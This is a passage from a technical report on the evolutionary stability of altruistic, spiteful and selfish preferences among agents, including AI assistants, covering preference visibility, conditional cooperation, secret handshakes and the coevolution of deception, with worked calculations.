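Hiding preferences also removes spite. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) found that when agents do not know each other's preferences, only selfish preferences are stable in games with quadratic payoffs, a class that includes the externality game. In the shared online service, where k = −1, a selfish newcomer could not invade the spiteful assistants because they recognised it. If its preferences are hidden, it earns 0.098 to their 0.094 and spreads, and the population moves to the selfish outcome, in which each assistant earns 0.111 (own arithmetic). Visible preferences therefore raise everyone's earnings in the game with k = 1/2 but lower them in the shared service.

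Agents can sometimes adjust to a partner without knowing its preferences. Heifetz and colleagues note that if an interaction lasts several rounds and each player chooses its best reply to the other's last move, play converges to the same equilibrium as if the two knew each other's preferences. In the game with k = 1/2, a resident of weight 1/3 that starts at 0.750 lowers its effort to 0.729 after its selfish partner chooses 0.6875. The partner then chooses 0.682 and the resident 0.727, the same efforts they would make if their preferences were visible (own arithmetic). The argument against hidden altruism is therefore strongest for short interactions between strangers. But in long interactions, a selfish agent that understands how its partner adjusts could deliberately act like an altruist.

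### Altruism that survives on mistaken beliefs

The results for hidden preferences assume that agents predict each other's behaviour correctly. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, argues that the results depend largely on this assumption. Agents that learn only from their own experience may never discover how others would respond to actions they never try. She therefore replaces Nash equilibrium with self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong as long as nothing the agent observes contradicts them.

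Her example is a three-step version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, it gets 1 and the second player gets 0. If it passes and the second player stops, they get 0 and 2. If both pass, the first player can stop, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or pass again, for payoffs of 2 and 4. The total rises at every step, so altruists, who here maximise the joint payoff, always pass. Selfish agents believe a partner would probably stop at its next chance, so they stop as soon as they can.

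Each agent is equally likely to play first or second. If a share q of the population is altruistic, I calculate that altruists receive 3q on average and selfish agents 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population. A selfish first player always receives 1 and never learns whether its partner would have passed.

The altruists' success depends on this ignorance among selfish agents. In a population made up almost entirely of altruists, a selfish agent with correct beliefs would earn 3 as first player, by passing and then stopping, and 4 as second player, by passing. Its average would be 3.5, compared with 3 for the altruists. Some experimentation by selfish agents would therefore be enough to undermine the result. Gamba shows that altruism can survive without visible preferences when selfish agents are ignorant in this way, but that protection would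 be fragile wherever users try out different setups and compare the results.

### Preferences that are visible in some matches

To model partial visibility, suppose that both players' preferences are common knowledge in a share p of matches, meaning that each player knows both altruism weights and knows that the other does too. In the remaining matches, neither player learns anything about its partner. The stable altruism weight in the externality game then depends on how much a little more altruism gains in visible matches and how much it loses in hidden ones. The calculation below is original to this report.

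Suppose that residents have weight α and make an effort of X with each other, whether their preferences are visible or hidden. A newcomer with a slightly higher weight works slightly harder. Residents already work more than is best for themselves, so each unit of effort that the newcomer adds directly lowers its payoff by αkX in either kind of match.

In a hidden match, the newcomer gets nothing in return for that cost. In a visible match, the resident replies to each extra unit with c = k(1 + α)/2 units of its own, and each of these is worth kX to the newcomer. Its net gain per extra unit is therefore kX(c − α). The newcomer also adds more effort in a visible match than in a hidden one, by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), because each player's extra effort prompts more from the other. A small change in weight is neither profitable nor costly when the gain across visible matches equals the loss across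 hidden ones:

p(c − α)/(1 − c²) = (1 − p)α.

At p = 1 this becomes α = c, which gives the earlier formula k/(2 − k), and at p = 0 it becomes α = 0. The table shows the solutions for the game with k = 1/2 and for the shared service, along with what each agent earns when everyone has the stable weight.

| Visibility p | Stable weight, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Stable weight, k = −1 | Payoff, k = −1 |
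|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.469 | −0.33 | 0.094 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.462 | −0.28 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.456 | −0.21 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.450 | −0.13 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.446 | −0.06 | 0.109 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.111 |

In the game with k = 1/2, altruism declines steadily as visibility p falls and disappears only when p is zero. At low visibility the stable weight is roughly 0.27p, so halving visibility halves the altruism that survives. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation collapses at any p below 1, as the next section shows. In the shared service, lower visibility weakens spite and raises everyone's earnings.

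Under this local condition, newcomers with nearly the same weight as the residents cannot do better, but the condition does not cover newcomers with very different weights. For k = 1/2 and p = 0.5, two such newcomers also earn less than residents of weight 0.15, who earn 0.4555. A selfish newcomer earns 0.4548, and a newcomer of weight 1/3 earns 0.4545.

Testing a population only against selfish newcomers can again make it look stable when it isn't. When k = 1/2, residents of weight 1/3 earn more than a selfish newcomer whenever visibility is above about 0.502. But at a visibility of 0.75, a newcomer of weight 0.24 earns 0.4690 while the residents earn 0.4688, so the newcomer spreads.

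Heifetz and colleagues analysed the same pattern of visibility for agents that misjudge m, the basic return on effort. They assumed that agents in hidden matches know the mix of types in the population and choose the effort that is best on average. From any starting mix that includes every type, the population converges to a single degree of overconfidence, which grows with visibility. With k = 1/2 and m = 1, the surviving agents act as if m were 1.091 when all matches are visible, 1.045 when half are and 1.009 when a tenth are (calculated here from their formula). The bias vanishes only if preferences are never visible or if neither player's effort affects the other. This result is stronger than the local condition above because it establishes where the population ends up, but they prove it for overconfidence, not for altruism.

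### When rare recognition is enough

Visible preferences can also let newcomers recognise each other and coordinate on a better outcome. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with the game described above, where two cooperators earn 6 each and two defectors earn 2 each. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, since an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 2. A population of defectors is therefore stable when preferences are hidden, even though its members would all earn more if they cooperated.

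Visibility works slightly differently in their model, where each agent learns its partner's preferences with probability p, independently of whether the partner learns the agent's. One agent may therefore know the other's preferences without the reverse being true.

Suppose that a few newcomers enter the population of defectors, and that each cooperates only when it recognises its partner as another newcomer. Against residents they always defect, so they earn 2, exactly as the residents do with each other. When two newcomers meet, there are three possible outcomes:

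- Both recognise each other, with probability p², and each earns 6.
- Only one recognises the other, with probability 2p(1 − p). It cooperates and gets 0, while its partner defects and gets 5, so the two average 2.5.
- Neither recognises the other, with probability (1 − p)², and each earns 2.

These add up to an average payoff of 2 + p + 3p² for a newcomer facing another newcomer, which is more than 2 for any p above zero. At p = 0.1 it is 2.13, so the newcomers spread even though an agent cannot tell whom it is facing nine times out of ten. They spread slowly at first because they rarely meet one another. When they make up one percent of the population, their average payoff is 2.0013, compared with 2 for the residents.

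Preferences with a plain altruism weight can produce this behaviour (own arithmetic). At p = 0.1, suppose newcomers have weight 0.6 and expect each other to cooperate on recognition. A newcomer that recognises another values cooperating at 3.66 and defecting at 3.38, so it cooperates. Facing a defecting resident, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 3.2, so it defects. A newcomer of weight 1 would cooperate with residents too, and they would exploit it. If newcomers of weight 0.6 instead expect each other to defect, they defect like everyone else and earn the same as the residents.

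The result also depends on recognition being free of mistakes. Suppose that newcomers cooperate by mistake with one resident in a hundred, and that each mistake lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the resident's by 3. At p = 0.1, the newcomers then do better than the residents only if they make up more than a sixth of the population, so a small group of them dies out (own arithmetic). Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, found that when the signal about a partner's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. Rare but certain information can therefore undermine a bad equilibrium that frequent but vague information leaves intact.

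Dekel and colleagues also proved more general results about outcomes in which everyone takes the same action. When preferences are visible almost all the time, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. Otherwise, newcomers could act like residents when they meet residents and earn more with each other. When preferences are almost never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, because residents recognise a selfish newcomer too rarely to deter it.

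An outcome that is both efficient and a strict Nash equilibrium is stable at every level of visibility. Residents that always prefer the efficient action take it whoever they meet, so a newcomer that does anything else against them earns less than it would by taking that action too. Newcomers also cannot earn more with each other than the residents earn. Mutual cooperation in the example has both properties. The donation game has no such outcome, since its only equilibrium, mutual defection, is inefficient.

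In the externality game, the stable weight of 1/3 does not meet the efficiency requirement. Even at full visibility, agents with this weight earn less than they would if they all made an effort of 1. Bester and Güth found the weight stable only against rivals with other altruism weights. A newcomer that makes an effort of 0.750 against residents and 1.000 with other newcomers earns the same as residents when it meets them and more when it meets another newcomer. Such newcomers spread, so the weight of 1/3 is not stable if they are possible.

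### Where visibility comes from

In all these models, the researcher chooses how visible preferences are, and that choice largely determines the conclusion. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, in his introduction to a symposium on the evolution of preferences. He wrote that the papers by Ok and Vega-Redondo and by Ely and Yilankaya showed how much the indirect evolutionary approach depends on observable preferences. In a passage that Gamba quotes, he concluded that the approach could answer this objection only if observability were "endogenously determined within the model". Ten years later, Arthur Robson and Samuelson wrote that the approach with hidden preferences "leads to no new results", because it produces the Nash equilibria that economists could already find by letting strategies evolve.

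Samuelson's objection also applies to the calculation for partial visibility above, which treats p as fixed. Agents have reasons to change p, and those reasons differ between games. The table shows what a single newcomer earns when its partners can see its preferences and when they cannot, with m = 1 (own arithmetic).

| Game | Newcomer's weight | Residents' weight | Payoff if visible | Payoff if hidden |
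|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| k = 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.465 | 0.473 |
| k = −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| k = −1 | −1/3 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.108 |

If agents could choose whether to prove their preferences, altruists in the game with k = 1/2 would want to and selfish agents would not. Once all altruists had disclosed theirs, silence would reveal an agent as selfish, so voluntary disclosure could make all preferences visible. In the shared service, the spiteful assistant gains from disclosure and the altruist gains from secrecy, so voluntary disclosure would help spite spread.

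These incentives depend on agents being unable to fake what they disclose. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, argued that an agent would benefit from mimicking the existing preferences while being materially selfish, so a model has to let preferences and the signals of them evolve together. Heifetz and colleagues did this for overconfidence by giving each agent both a bias and a signal of it, with a penalty that grows with the gap between the two. The bias that survives is smaller than when biases are fully visible, and it approaches the full-visibility level only as the penalty for deception becomes prohibitively large.

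## Unconditional and conditional altruists in the prisoner's dilemma

In the externality game, an altruist can be slightly more or less generous, and its partner can adjust in response. The donation game allows only two choices, and a selfish agent defects whatever it expects its partner to do, so altruists can protect themselves only by withholding cooperation from selfish agents. A fixed altruism weight never produces this behavior, because it makes an agent treat every partner alike.

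### Preferences that depend on what the partner will do

Dekel and colleagues allow an agent to rank the four possible outcomes of the game in any way at all. Since there are only two actions, all that matters about a ranking is which action it favours at each probability that the partner will cooperate. That leaves five types of agent:

- agents that always prefer to cooperate;
- agents that always prefer to defect;
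- agents that prefer to cooperate if the chance that their partner will cooperate is above some threshold t;
- agents that prefer to cooperate only if their partner is likely enough to defect;
- agents that are indifferent between the two actions, whatever their partner does.

Suppose that every agent can see its partner's preferences. This does not help residents that always cooperate, because they prefer to cooperate even with a newcomer that they know will defect. Nor does it help agents that cooperate only with likely defectors, because a defecting newcomer also earns 3 against them. Newcomers that cooperate only with each other can invade residents that always defect, as the first section showed.

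This leaves the agents with a threshold t. If t is 0.5, two residents can cooperate and earn 2 each, and they defect against a partner that is sure to defect. But a newcomer can cooperate just often enough to keep residents cooperating. A newcomer that cooperates six times in ten earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, because residents still prefer to cooperate with it, while a resident that meets it earns only 0.8. If the newcomer is indifferent between its two actions, it has no reason to change how often it cooperates, so the pairing is in equilibrium. This works against any threshold below 1, since a newcomer that cooperates with a probability just above t earns almost 3 − t, which is more than 2.

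In Dekel and colleagues' result, only the type with a threshold of exactly 1, which cooperates only when its partner is certain to cooperate, can sustain cooperation. A newcomer that defects even occasionally earns nothing against such residents. A newcomer that always cooperates earns at most 2, which is what the residents earn.

These residents have a weak motive to cooperate. An agent that strictly preferred to cooperate with a partner certain to cooperate would also prefer to cooperate with one almost certain to, so its threshold would be below 1. An agent with a threshold of 1 must therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate, and it defects if there is any doubt.

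Any visibility below 1 creates that doubt. Suppose each agent recognises its partner's type 99 times in 100, independently of whether the partner recognises it, and one agent in a thousand is a defector. A resident that fails to recognise its partner defects, because there is a small chance that the partner is a defector. A resident that recognises a fellow resident also defects, because the other may have failed to recognise it and would then defect. Cooperation therefore disappears from the whole population. Everyone then earns 0, so the defectors earn no more than the residents, but nothing restores cooperation. A lower threshold would prevent this collapse, but then newcomers that cooperate just often enough to meet it could invade.

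Universal defection does not last at partial visibility either, because newcomers that cooperate only when they recognise one another can invade it, as in the previous section. In the donation game, the newcomers' preferences only need a threshold below p (own arithmetic).

### Fixed rules and the c/b threshold

Conditional altruism is much sturdier in a simpler model, in which agents follow rules and do not work out what their preferences require. The calculations that follow are this report's own. Suppose that the population contains three kinds of agent:

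- unconditional altruists, which cooperate with everyone;
- conditional altruists, which detect a selfish partner with probability p and defect against it, and which cooperate in all other cases;
- selfish agents, which always defect.

Conditional altruists make up a share v of the population and selfish agents a share s. An unconditional altruist receives 3 from every altruist it meets and always pays 1, so it earns 3(1 − s) − 1. A conditional altruist earns ps more, because it detects a selfish partner with probability p and then avoids paying 1. A selfish agent receives 3 from every altruist except the conditional ones that detect it, so it earns 3(1 − s − pv).

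While selfish agents are rare, altruists earn about 2 and a selfish newcomer earns 3(1 − pv). The newcomer fails to spread if pv is above 1/3. For any values of b and c, the condition is

pv > c/b.

At p = 0.9, at least 37 percent of the population must be conditional altruists. The rest can be unconditional altruists, because the conditional ones lower selfish agents' average payoff enough to protect everyone. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for other values of p.

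| Detection probability p | Conditional altruists needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| below 1/3 | no share is enough |

A larger benefit lowers the share of conditional altruists needed to keep selfish agents from spreading. If b were 10, with c still 1 and a detection probability of 0.5, that share would be only 20 percent. The ratio c/b also sets the threshold for assortment, which a later section derives.

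### Drift

Conditional altruists protect the population from selfish agents only while they are common enough, and selection does not keep them common when selfish agents are absent. Their only advantage over unconditional altruists is the term ps, which is zero when s is zero. Both kinds then earn 2, so their shares can change for reasons unrelated to payoffs. For example, users might drop a check that never seems to catch anyone, or prefer a shorter instruction. This does not lower anyone's payoff until v falls below 37 percent, when selfish newcomers can invade.

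An invasion by selfish agents can correct itself, because conditional altruists earn more than unconditional ones once selfish agents are present. Under the imitation rule from the first section, with p = 0.9, if the share of conditional altruists starts above one in eighteen, it rises as long as any selfish agents remain. The table shows what happens when a very small number of selfish agents arrive.

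| Conditional share at arrival | Peak share of selfish agents | Conditional share when they have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| below 5.6% | they take over | 0% |

After each outbreak, the share of conditional altruists is back above the threshold and can drift again. The damage from the next outbreak depends on how far the share has drifted before selfish agents arrive. A steady trickle of selfish newcomers would therefore protect altruists better than a long period without any, because it would keep rewarding the conditional ones.

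When there are no selfish agents, selection removes conditional altruists if checking lowers their payoff. If a check takes 0.01 from each conditional altruist in every match, they earn 1.99 and unconditional altruists earn 2, so the conditional share falls steadily. All three kinds earn the same when 37 percent of agents are conditional altruists and 1.1 percent are selfish, but this balance is unstable, and any small departure from it grows into widening swings.

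Mistakes about altruists have the opposite effect. If conditional altruists wrongly defect against 2 percent of the altruists they meet, both kinds of altruist receive less by the same amount, but only the conditional ones gain from defecting. They then earn slightly more than unconditional altruists even when no selfish agents are around, so they are not lost to drift. But an agent that wrongly defected against 5 percent of altruists would earn still more, so selection would favour increasingly suspicious agents unless others noticed and responded.

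### Why fixed rules are more forgiving

Cooperation can survive at a detection probability of 0.9, or even 0.4, in the rule-based model, but it fails at 0.99 in the model of Dekel and colleagues. The results differ because a conditional altruist that follows a rule cooperates with every partner it has not identified as selfish, without considering whether cooperation is still worthwhile. It does so even if it knows that some selfish agents go undetected or that its partner may have failed to recognise it. The same doubts destroy cooperation among agents with a threshold of 1.

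The simpler model also leaves out rival strategies, such as partial cooperation. If a newcomer cooperated six times in ten and the check classed it as an altruist, it would earn 2.4 from a population of conditional altruists and spread, whatever the value of p. Conditional altruism is therefore safe only if its check also catches partly cooperative agents.

DiGiovanni and colleagues found that fixed behaviour had the opposite effect in the externality game, where fixed-action agents undermine altruism. A conditional altruist also follows a fixed rule, but unlike an agent with a fixed effort, it responds to selfish partners.

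Both models can describe AI agents. An assistant follows a rule if its instructions tell it to cooperate unless a check flags the other party. An assistant that decides case by case whether cooperating serves its objective, given what the other party will probably do, is closer to the agents of Dekel and colleagues. The chain of doubts matters more when such an assistant reasons more carefully.

### Conditional cooperation from a plain altruism weight

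*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* identifies the prisoner's dilemmas in which a plain altruism weight can make an agent cooperate conditionally. In its main example, two cooperators earn R each, two defectors earn 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0.

When R = 4.5, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 (from 5 to 4.5), but cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 (from 1 to 0). An agent with an altruism weight α between 1/9 and 1/4 accepts the smaller loss but not the larger one, so it cooperates with a partner that cooperates and defects against one that defects. Agents with a higher weight always cooperate, and those with a lower weight always defect. The middle group exists only if R is above 4. In the donation game it never exists, because cooperating always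 lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

When two conditional cooperators meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In the main simulations they instead play the equilibrium in which each randomizes between cooperating and defecting. Two agents with α = 0.2 then each cooperate only one time in three. These are the payoffs when such agents meet the other two types (own arithmetic).

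| Agent | Against selfish | Against conditional | Against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2.06 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each type can invade one of the others. Conditional cooperators spread among selfish agents because they earn more with each other. Unconditional cooperators spread among conditional ones because they earn 4.5 against them, while conditional cooperators earn only 2.06 with each other. Selfish agents then spread among unconditional cooperators, against whom they earn 5.

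These cycles appear whenever R is above 4 in simulations that start with 10,000 selfish agents. In the rule-based model, unconditional altruists replace conditional ones by chance, but here selection favours the unconditional altruists. Cooperation evolves, but selfish agents keep returning, so this is at best a partial solution. Supplementary simulations in which pairs settle on one of the other equilibria give similar results. All the simulations assume that every agent knows its partner's altruism weight exactly.

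### Reciprocal preferences

Agents can also become conditional altruists in the donation game if their altruism weight depends on the partner. The economist David Levine proposed preferences of this kind in 1998, and Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, studied how a modified version evolves. In their version, each agent has a basic altruism level a, between 0 and 1, and a strength of reciprocity λ. The weight it gives to a partner with altruism level a′ is

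(a + λ(a′ − a)) / (1 + λ).

An agent with a = 0.9 and λ = 1.5 places a weight of 0.36 on a partner of its own type. This is above 1/3, so it cooperates in the donation game. It places a weight of −0.18 on a selfish partner, so it defects and would even accept a small loss to make that partner lose more (own arithmetic).

Sethi and Somanathan show that reciprocal preferences can invade a selfish population in a class of games where an agent's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions, as in the shared online service. This holds whether agents meet at random or tend to meet their own kind. A reciprocal agent can be spiteful towards selfish partners and kind to sufficiently altruistic ones, whereas a fixed attitude may suit only one kind of interaction.

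Reciprocal agents can still be vulnerable to one another. Suppose that everyone in the donation game has a = 0.9 and λ = 1.5, and a newcomer arrives with the same a but λ = 1.8. The residents cooperate with it because its altruism level equals theirs. The newcomer divides its altruism level by 2.8 instead of 2.5, so it gives the residents a weight of 0.32, just under the 1/3 needed for cooperation, and defects. It earns 3, while the residents earn 2 with one another, so it spreads even though all preferences are visible (own arithmetic). The residents fail because they respond to a partner's altruism level and not to how that partner will treat them.

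### Preferences that depend on the partner's type

Residents could avoid this mistake by responding to every difference between themselves and a newcomer. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, kept almost all of Dekel and colleagues' model but let an agent's preferences depend directly on its partner's type. They call an agent discriminating if it treats different types differently in the same situation.

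Their main result uses an agent that has one set of preferences towards its own type and wants to minimise the material payoff of every other type. Suppose that in the donation game it always prefers to cooperate with its own type. Residents then give nothing to a newcomer they recognise. If they do not recognise it, they assume it is one of them, as nearly every partner is, and cooperate. A newcomer that always defects therefore earns 3(1 − p) while the residents earn 2, so it fails to spread if p is above 1/3 (my arithmetic).

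This is the same condition as in the rule-based model when every altruist is conditional, but here it holds against every possible type of newcomer, including the agent that cooperates six times in ten. The chain of doubts also never starts. The residents cooperate with their own type because of what it is, not because they expect it to cooperate, so a small chance of meeting a defector does not change what they do.

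Unconditional altruists cannot drift into this population, because the residents treat them as outsiders too. At p = 0.9, an unconditional altruist among the residents earns 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7. However, the residents also punish harmless newcomers. If two populations of such agents met, each would defect against the other, even though both cooperate fully among themselves. An AI agent built this way would also have to decide whether an updated version of itself with a slightly different objective still counts as its own type.

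Discrimination can stabilise mostly uncooperative behaviour as well as cooperation. Herold and Kuzmics prove that, if visibility is high enough, this type of agent can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives players more than they could guarantee themselves whatever their partner did. In the donation game that guaranteed payoff is 0, which an agent can secure by defecting. A population whose members cooperate with each other only one time in ten, and earn 0.2, can therefore be as stable as one that always cooperates. Newcomers that always cooperate with each other cannot change this, because the residents defect against them. With these agents in the model, high visibility preserves whatever behaviour is already established, so the indirect evolutionary approach predicts very little.

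The agents of Dekel and colleagues are no longer stable once discriminating agents are possible. Suppose the residents have a threshold of 1 and cooperate at full visibility. Newcomers might treat everyone present exactly as the residents do but be especially fond of a third type that does not yet exist. The newcomers earn the same as the residents, so they can become common by drift. If the third type then appears and defects, the newcomers still cooperate with it, so it earns 3 and spreads. Herold and Kuzmics show that non-discriminating preferences can be destabilized in this way in every game where the highest possible payoff is above what players can earn by all acting alike, which includes the prisoner's dilemma.

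They doubt that players would reveal their preferences truthfully if asked, since the answer affects how others treat them. They suggest thinking of visibility as a difference that agents cannot hide, like a genetic code that others can sense. The later section on agents that can read each other's code discusses whether AI agents can have anything comparable. There too, programs that recognise unconditional cooperators exploit them.

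### Learning from a partner's behaviour

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to a partner's actions, so they don't need to see its preferences. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) modeled two agents that play many rounds and gradually revise their strategies. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After each game, which averages about a thousand rounds, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy and adopts it if the change would better serve its objective against the same partner.

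A selfish learner adopts changes that raise its own payoff. The alternative learner mostly tries to raise the sum of the two players' payoffs when they are close, and to reduce the gap when they are far apart. In the donation game, it pursues the sum 61 percent of the time if the payoffs differ by 0.1, but only about 1 percent of the time if they differ by 0.3 (calculated here from their formula). It is therefore a conditional altruist, because its generosity depends on how its payoff compares with its partner's.

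With b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners came to cooperate in only about 6 percent of 100,000 runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was the alternative learner, most pairs ended up cooperating, even when both began by always defecting. When both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the alternative learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first, but its concern for equal payoffs limits the loss. As it becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner has cooperated, cooperating starts to benefit the selfish learner too, so the selfish learner also shifts toward cooperation out of self-interest.

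The selfish learner's response resembles that of the selfish agent in the externality game, which works harder when it sees that its partner is an altruist. The learner needs to know only whether changing its own strategy would raise its payoff. This assumption is still demanding, because the learner has to judge correctly how a strategy it has not yet used would do against its partner's current one.

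McAvoy and colleagues then let the two kinds of learner compete. Learners met at random, and the kind with the higher average payoff grew. The result depended on how many chances to revise their strategies the learners had before anyone compared payoffs:

- With fewer than about 20, selfish learners displaced the others.
- With somewhat more, whichever kind was already common could persist.
- With more than about 60, the alternative learners took over, even from a starting share of one in a thousand.

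In every game McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the alternative learner it was paired with. Selfish learners could still die out because they did so badly against each other. This is the case described in the first section, where altruists spread even though they earn less than the selfish agents they play against.

Both objectives, total payoff and equal payoffs, are necessary. A learner that optimized only for total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected. A learner that optimized only for equal payoffs achieved them, but at a low level. One that combined fairness with self-interest did about as well as a selfish learner.

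The competition included few rival learners. The selfish learner is naive because it evaluates small changes only by their payoff against its partner's current strategy, and a learner that predicted how its partner would adjust might do better. McAvoy and colleagues also tuned the alternative learner's tolerance of inequality separately for most games, although they report similar results with a single value throughout. In some games where selfish learners already reach the highest average payoff, the alternative learner could not invade because it only makes the division of payoffs fairer.

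If users compare AI agents after only a few dealings with each partner, the selfish agents will look better and users will copy them, even where the altruistic agents would have earned more in the end.

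## Selfish agents that pass as altruists

Conditional altruists cooperate only with partners that look altruistic, so a selfish agent gains if it can look altruistic too. The blush, Frank's example, avoids this problem because people cannot blush at will. He models market failures that people can solve only by committing to something that will later seem unattractive, such as returning money they could keep. Someone who could blush on demand would win the same trust and still keep the money. A sign of altruism therefore protects altruists only if selfish agents would lose more by faking it than they would gain.

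### The price of a convincing fake

Suppose that everyone in the donation game cooperates with any partner that looks altruistic. Residents earn b − c, which is 2. A selfish newcomer pays f in each match to look altruistic, fools every partner and defects. It earns b − f, so it invades if

f < c.

With the running values, an imitator does better than the residents if faking lowers its payoff by less than 1, the amount it saves by not cooperating. The size of the benefit b makes no difference, because the imitator and the residents all receive it.

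The benefit matters once residents catch some of the fakes. If a resident sees through the imitator with probability q and then defects, the imitator earns b(1 − q) − f, and it invades if

f < c − qb.

Each percentage point of detection now reduces the imitator's payoff by 0.03, so even modest detection removes most of its profit. At q = 0.2, imitation succeeds only if faking altruism lowers the imitator's payoff by less than 0.4. Above q = 1/3, it fails even if faking doesn't lower the payoff at all. This limit of 1/3 is the c/b threshold from the previous section, applied to a population in which every altruist is conditional.

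Residents that are too suspicious make it easier for fakes to profit. If residents mistake a share r of genuine altruists for fakes, each mistake deprives one altruist of 3 and saves another 1, so residents earn only 2(1 − r). The table shows how much payoff an agent can give up to fake altruism and still profit, for r = 0 and r = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

| Chance q of catching a fake | Fake pays if it costs less than (r = 0) | Fake pays if it costs less than (r = 0.1) |
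|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | never | never |

A signal that greatly reduces a selfish agent's payoff does not protect altruists if it reduces theirs by the same amount. Suppose that every agent needs a certificate that reduces its payoff by 0.5 per match. Residents then earn 1.5 and an undetected imitator 2.5, so the imitator's lead is still 1. The protection depends on how much more the signal reduces a selfish agent's payoff than an altruist's.

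A one-off cost gives little protection against an agent that interacts often. If building a convincing imitation costs 50, an imitator that plays 40 matches has a cost of 1.25 per match and ends up worse off. Over 1,000 matches the cost falls to 0.05 per match, and users who copy the finished imitation may avoid it entirely.

Detection also helps altruists less when imitators are common, because altruists lose 1 to each imitator they miss. For example, if q = 0.5 and faking is free, altruists earn more than imitators only while they make up more than half of the population. A faking cost of f = 0.2 lowers that share to 30 percent. If imitation is perfect, conditional altruists cooperate with everyone, and imitators earn 1 − f more than altruists, whatever the population mix, just as selfish agents earn 1 more than unconditional altruists (own arithmetic).

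### The secret handshake

Signals can also help cooperators enter a selfish population. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others. He introduced a newcomer that sends a costless signal, plays the higher-payoff strategy with partners that send it too, and otherwise does what the residents do. This approach, which economists call a secret handshake, lets newcomers spread in the same way as the rare but certain recognition described earlier.

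The handshake is safe from imitators in the earlier game where two cooperators earn 6 each, because a selfish agent that copied the signal and then defected would get only 5. But Robson's argument applies only to games with at least two stable strategies, and the donation game has only one.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, with a signal that may lower the sender's payoff. Their handshakers cooperate with each other, defect against everyone else, and can invade a population that always defects. But Wiseman and Yilankaya point out that other newcomers can then invade by imitating the handshake.

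The donation game shows how this happens (own arithmetic). Suppose that the signal costs 0.01 per match.

- Handshakers that make up a share s of a selfish population earn 2s − 0.01 on average, and the others earn 0. Handshakers therefore spread once they exceed half a percent.
- When nearly everyone is a handshaker, an agent that sends the signal and defects earns 2.99 to their 1.99, so imitators spread.
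- When nearly everyone is an imitator, the signal no longer brings any cooperation. An agent that defects without signalling saves 0.01, so the population returns to plain defection.

Handshakers can then enter again with the same signal. If signalling doesn't reduce fitness, the old signal stays in the population, so new handshakers need a different one.

Learning the signal may reduce an imitator's payoff but not a handshaker's. If the reduction is 0.2 per match, imitators do worse than handshakers until handshakers make up a fifth of the population. A handshake can therefore be secure while it is rare but become worth copying as it spreads.

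Cooperation can recur even when selfish agents imitate cooperators. The published version of *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* models a repeated game with a signal before each round. In this model, cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as new types become extremely rare. Cooperators keep reappearing, though selfish imitators can displace each new group.

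### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Samuelson's objection was that a model should let preferences and the signals of them evolve together. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, took a step in that direction by giving each agent both preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Level 1 has no fitness penalty, and the penalty grows with each higher level. Agents meet at random, and their types spread according to material payoff minus this penalty.

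When two agents with different levels of sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. The partner then does what it prefers given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two agents are at the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

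Heller and Mohlin's main result covers all generic games, in which no two outcomes give the same payoff or the same total. In a stable population playing such a game, everyone in every match takes the action that maximises the players' combined payoff, which in the donation game is cooperation.

Part of the proof uses a secret handshake argument. If the most sophisticated residents did not cooperate with one another, equally sophisticated newcomers that cooperated among themselves could invade. Imitators of the same level cannot exploit this handshake, because agents of equal sophistication always see each other's preferences.

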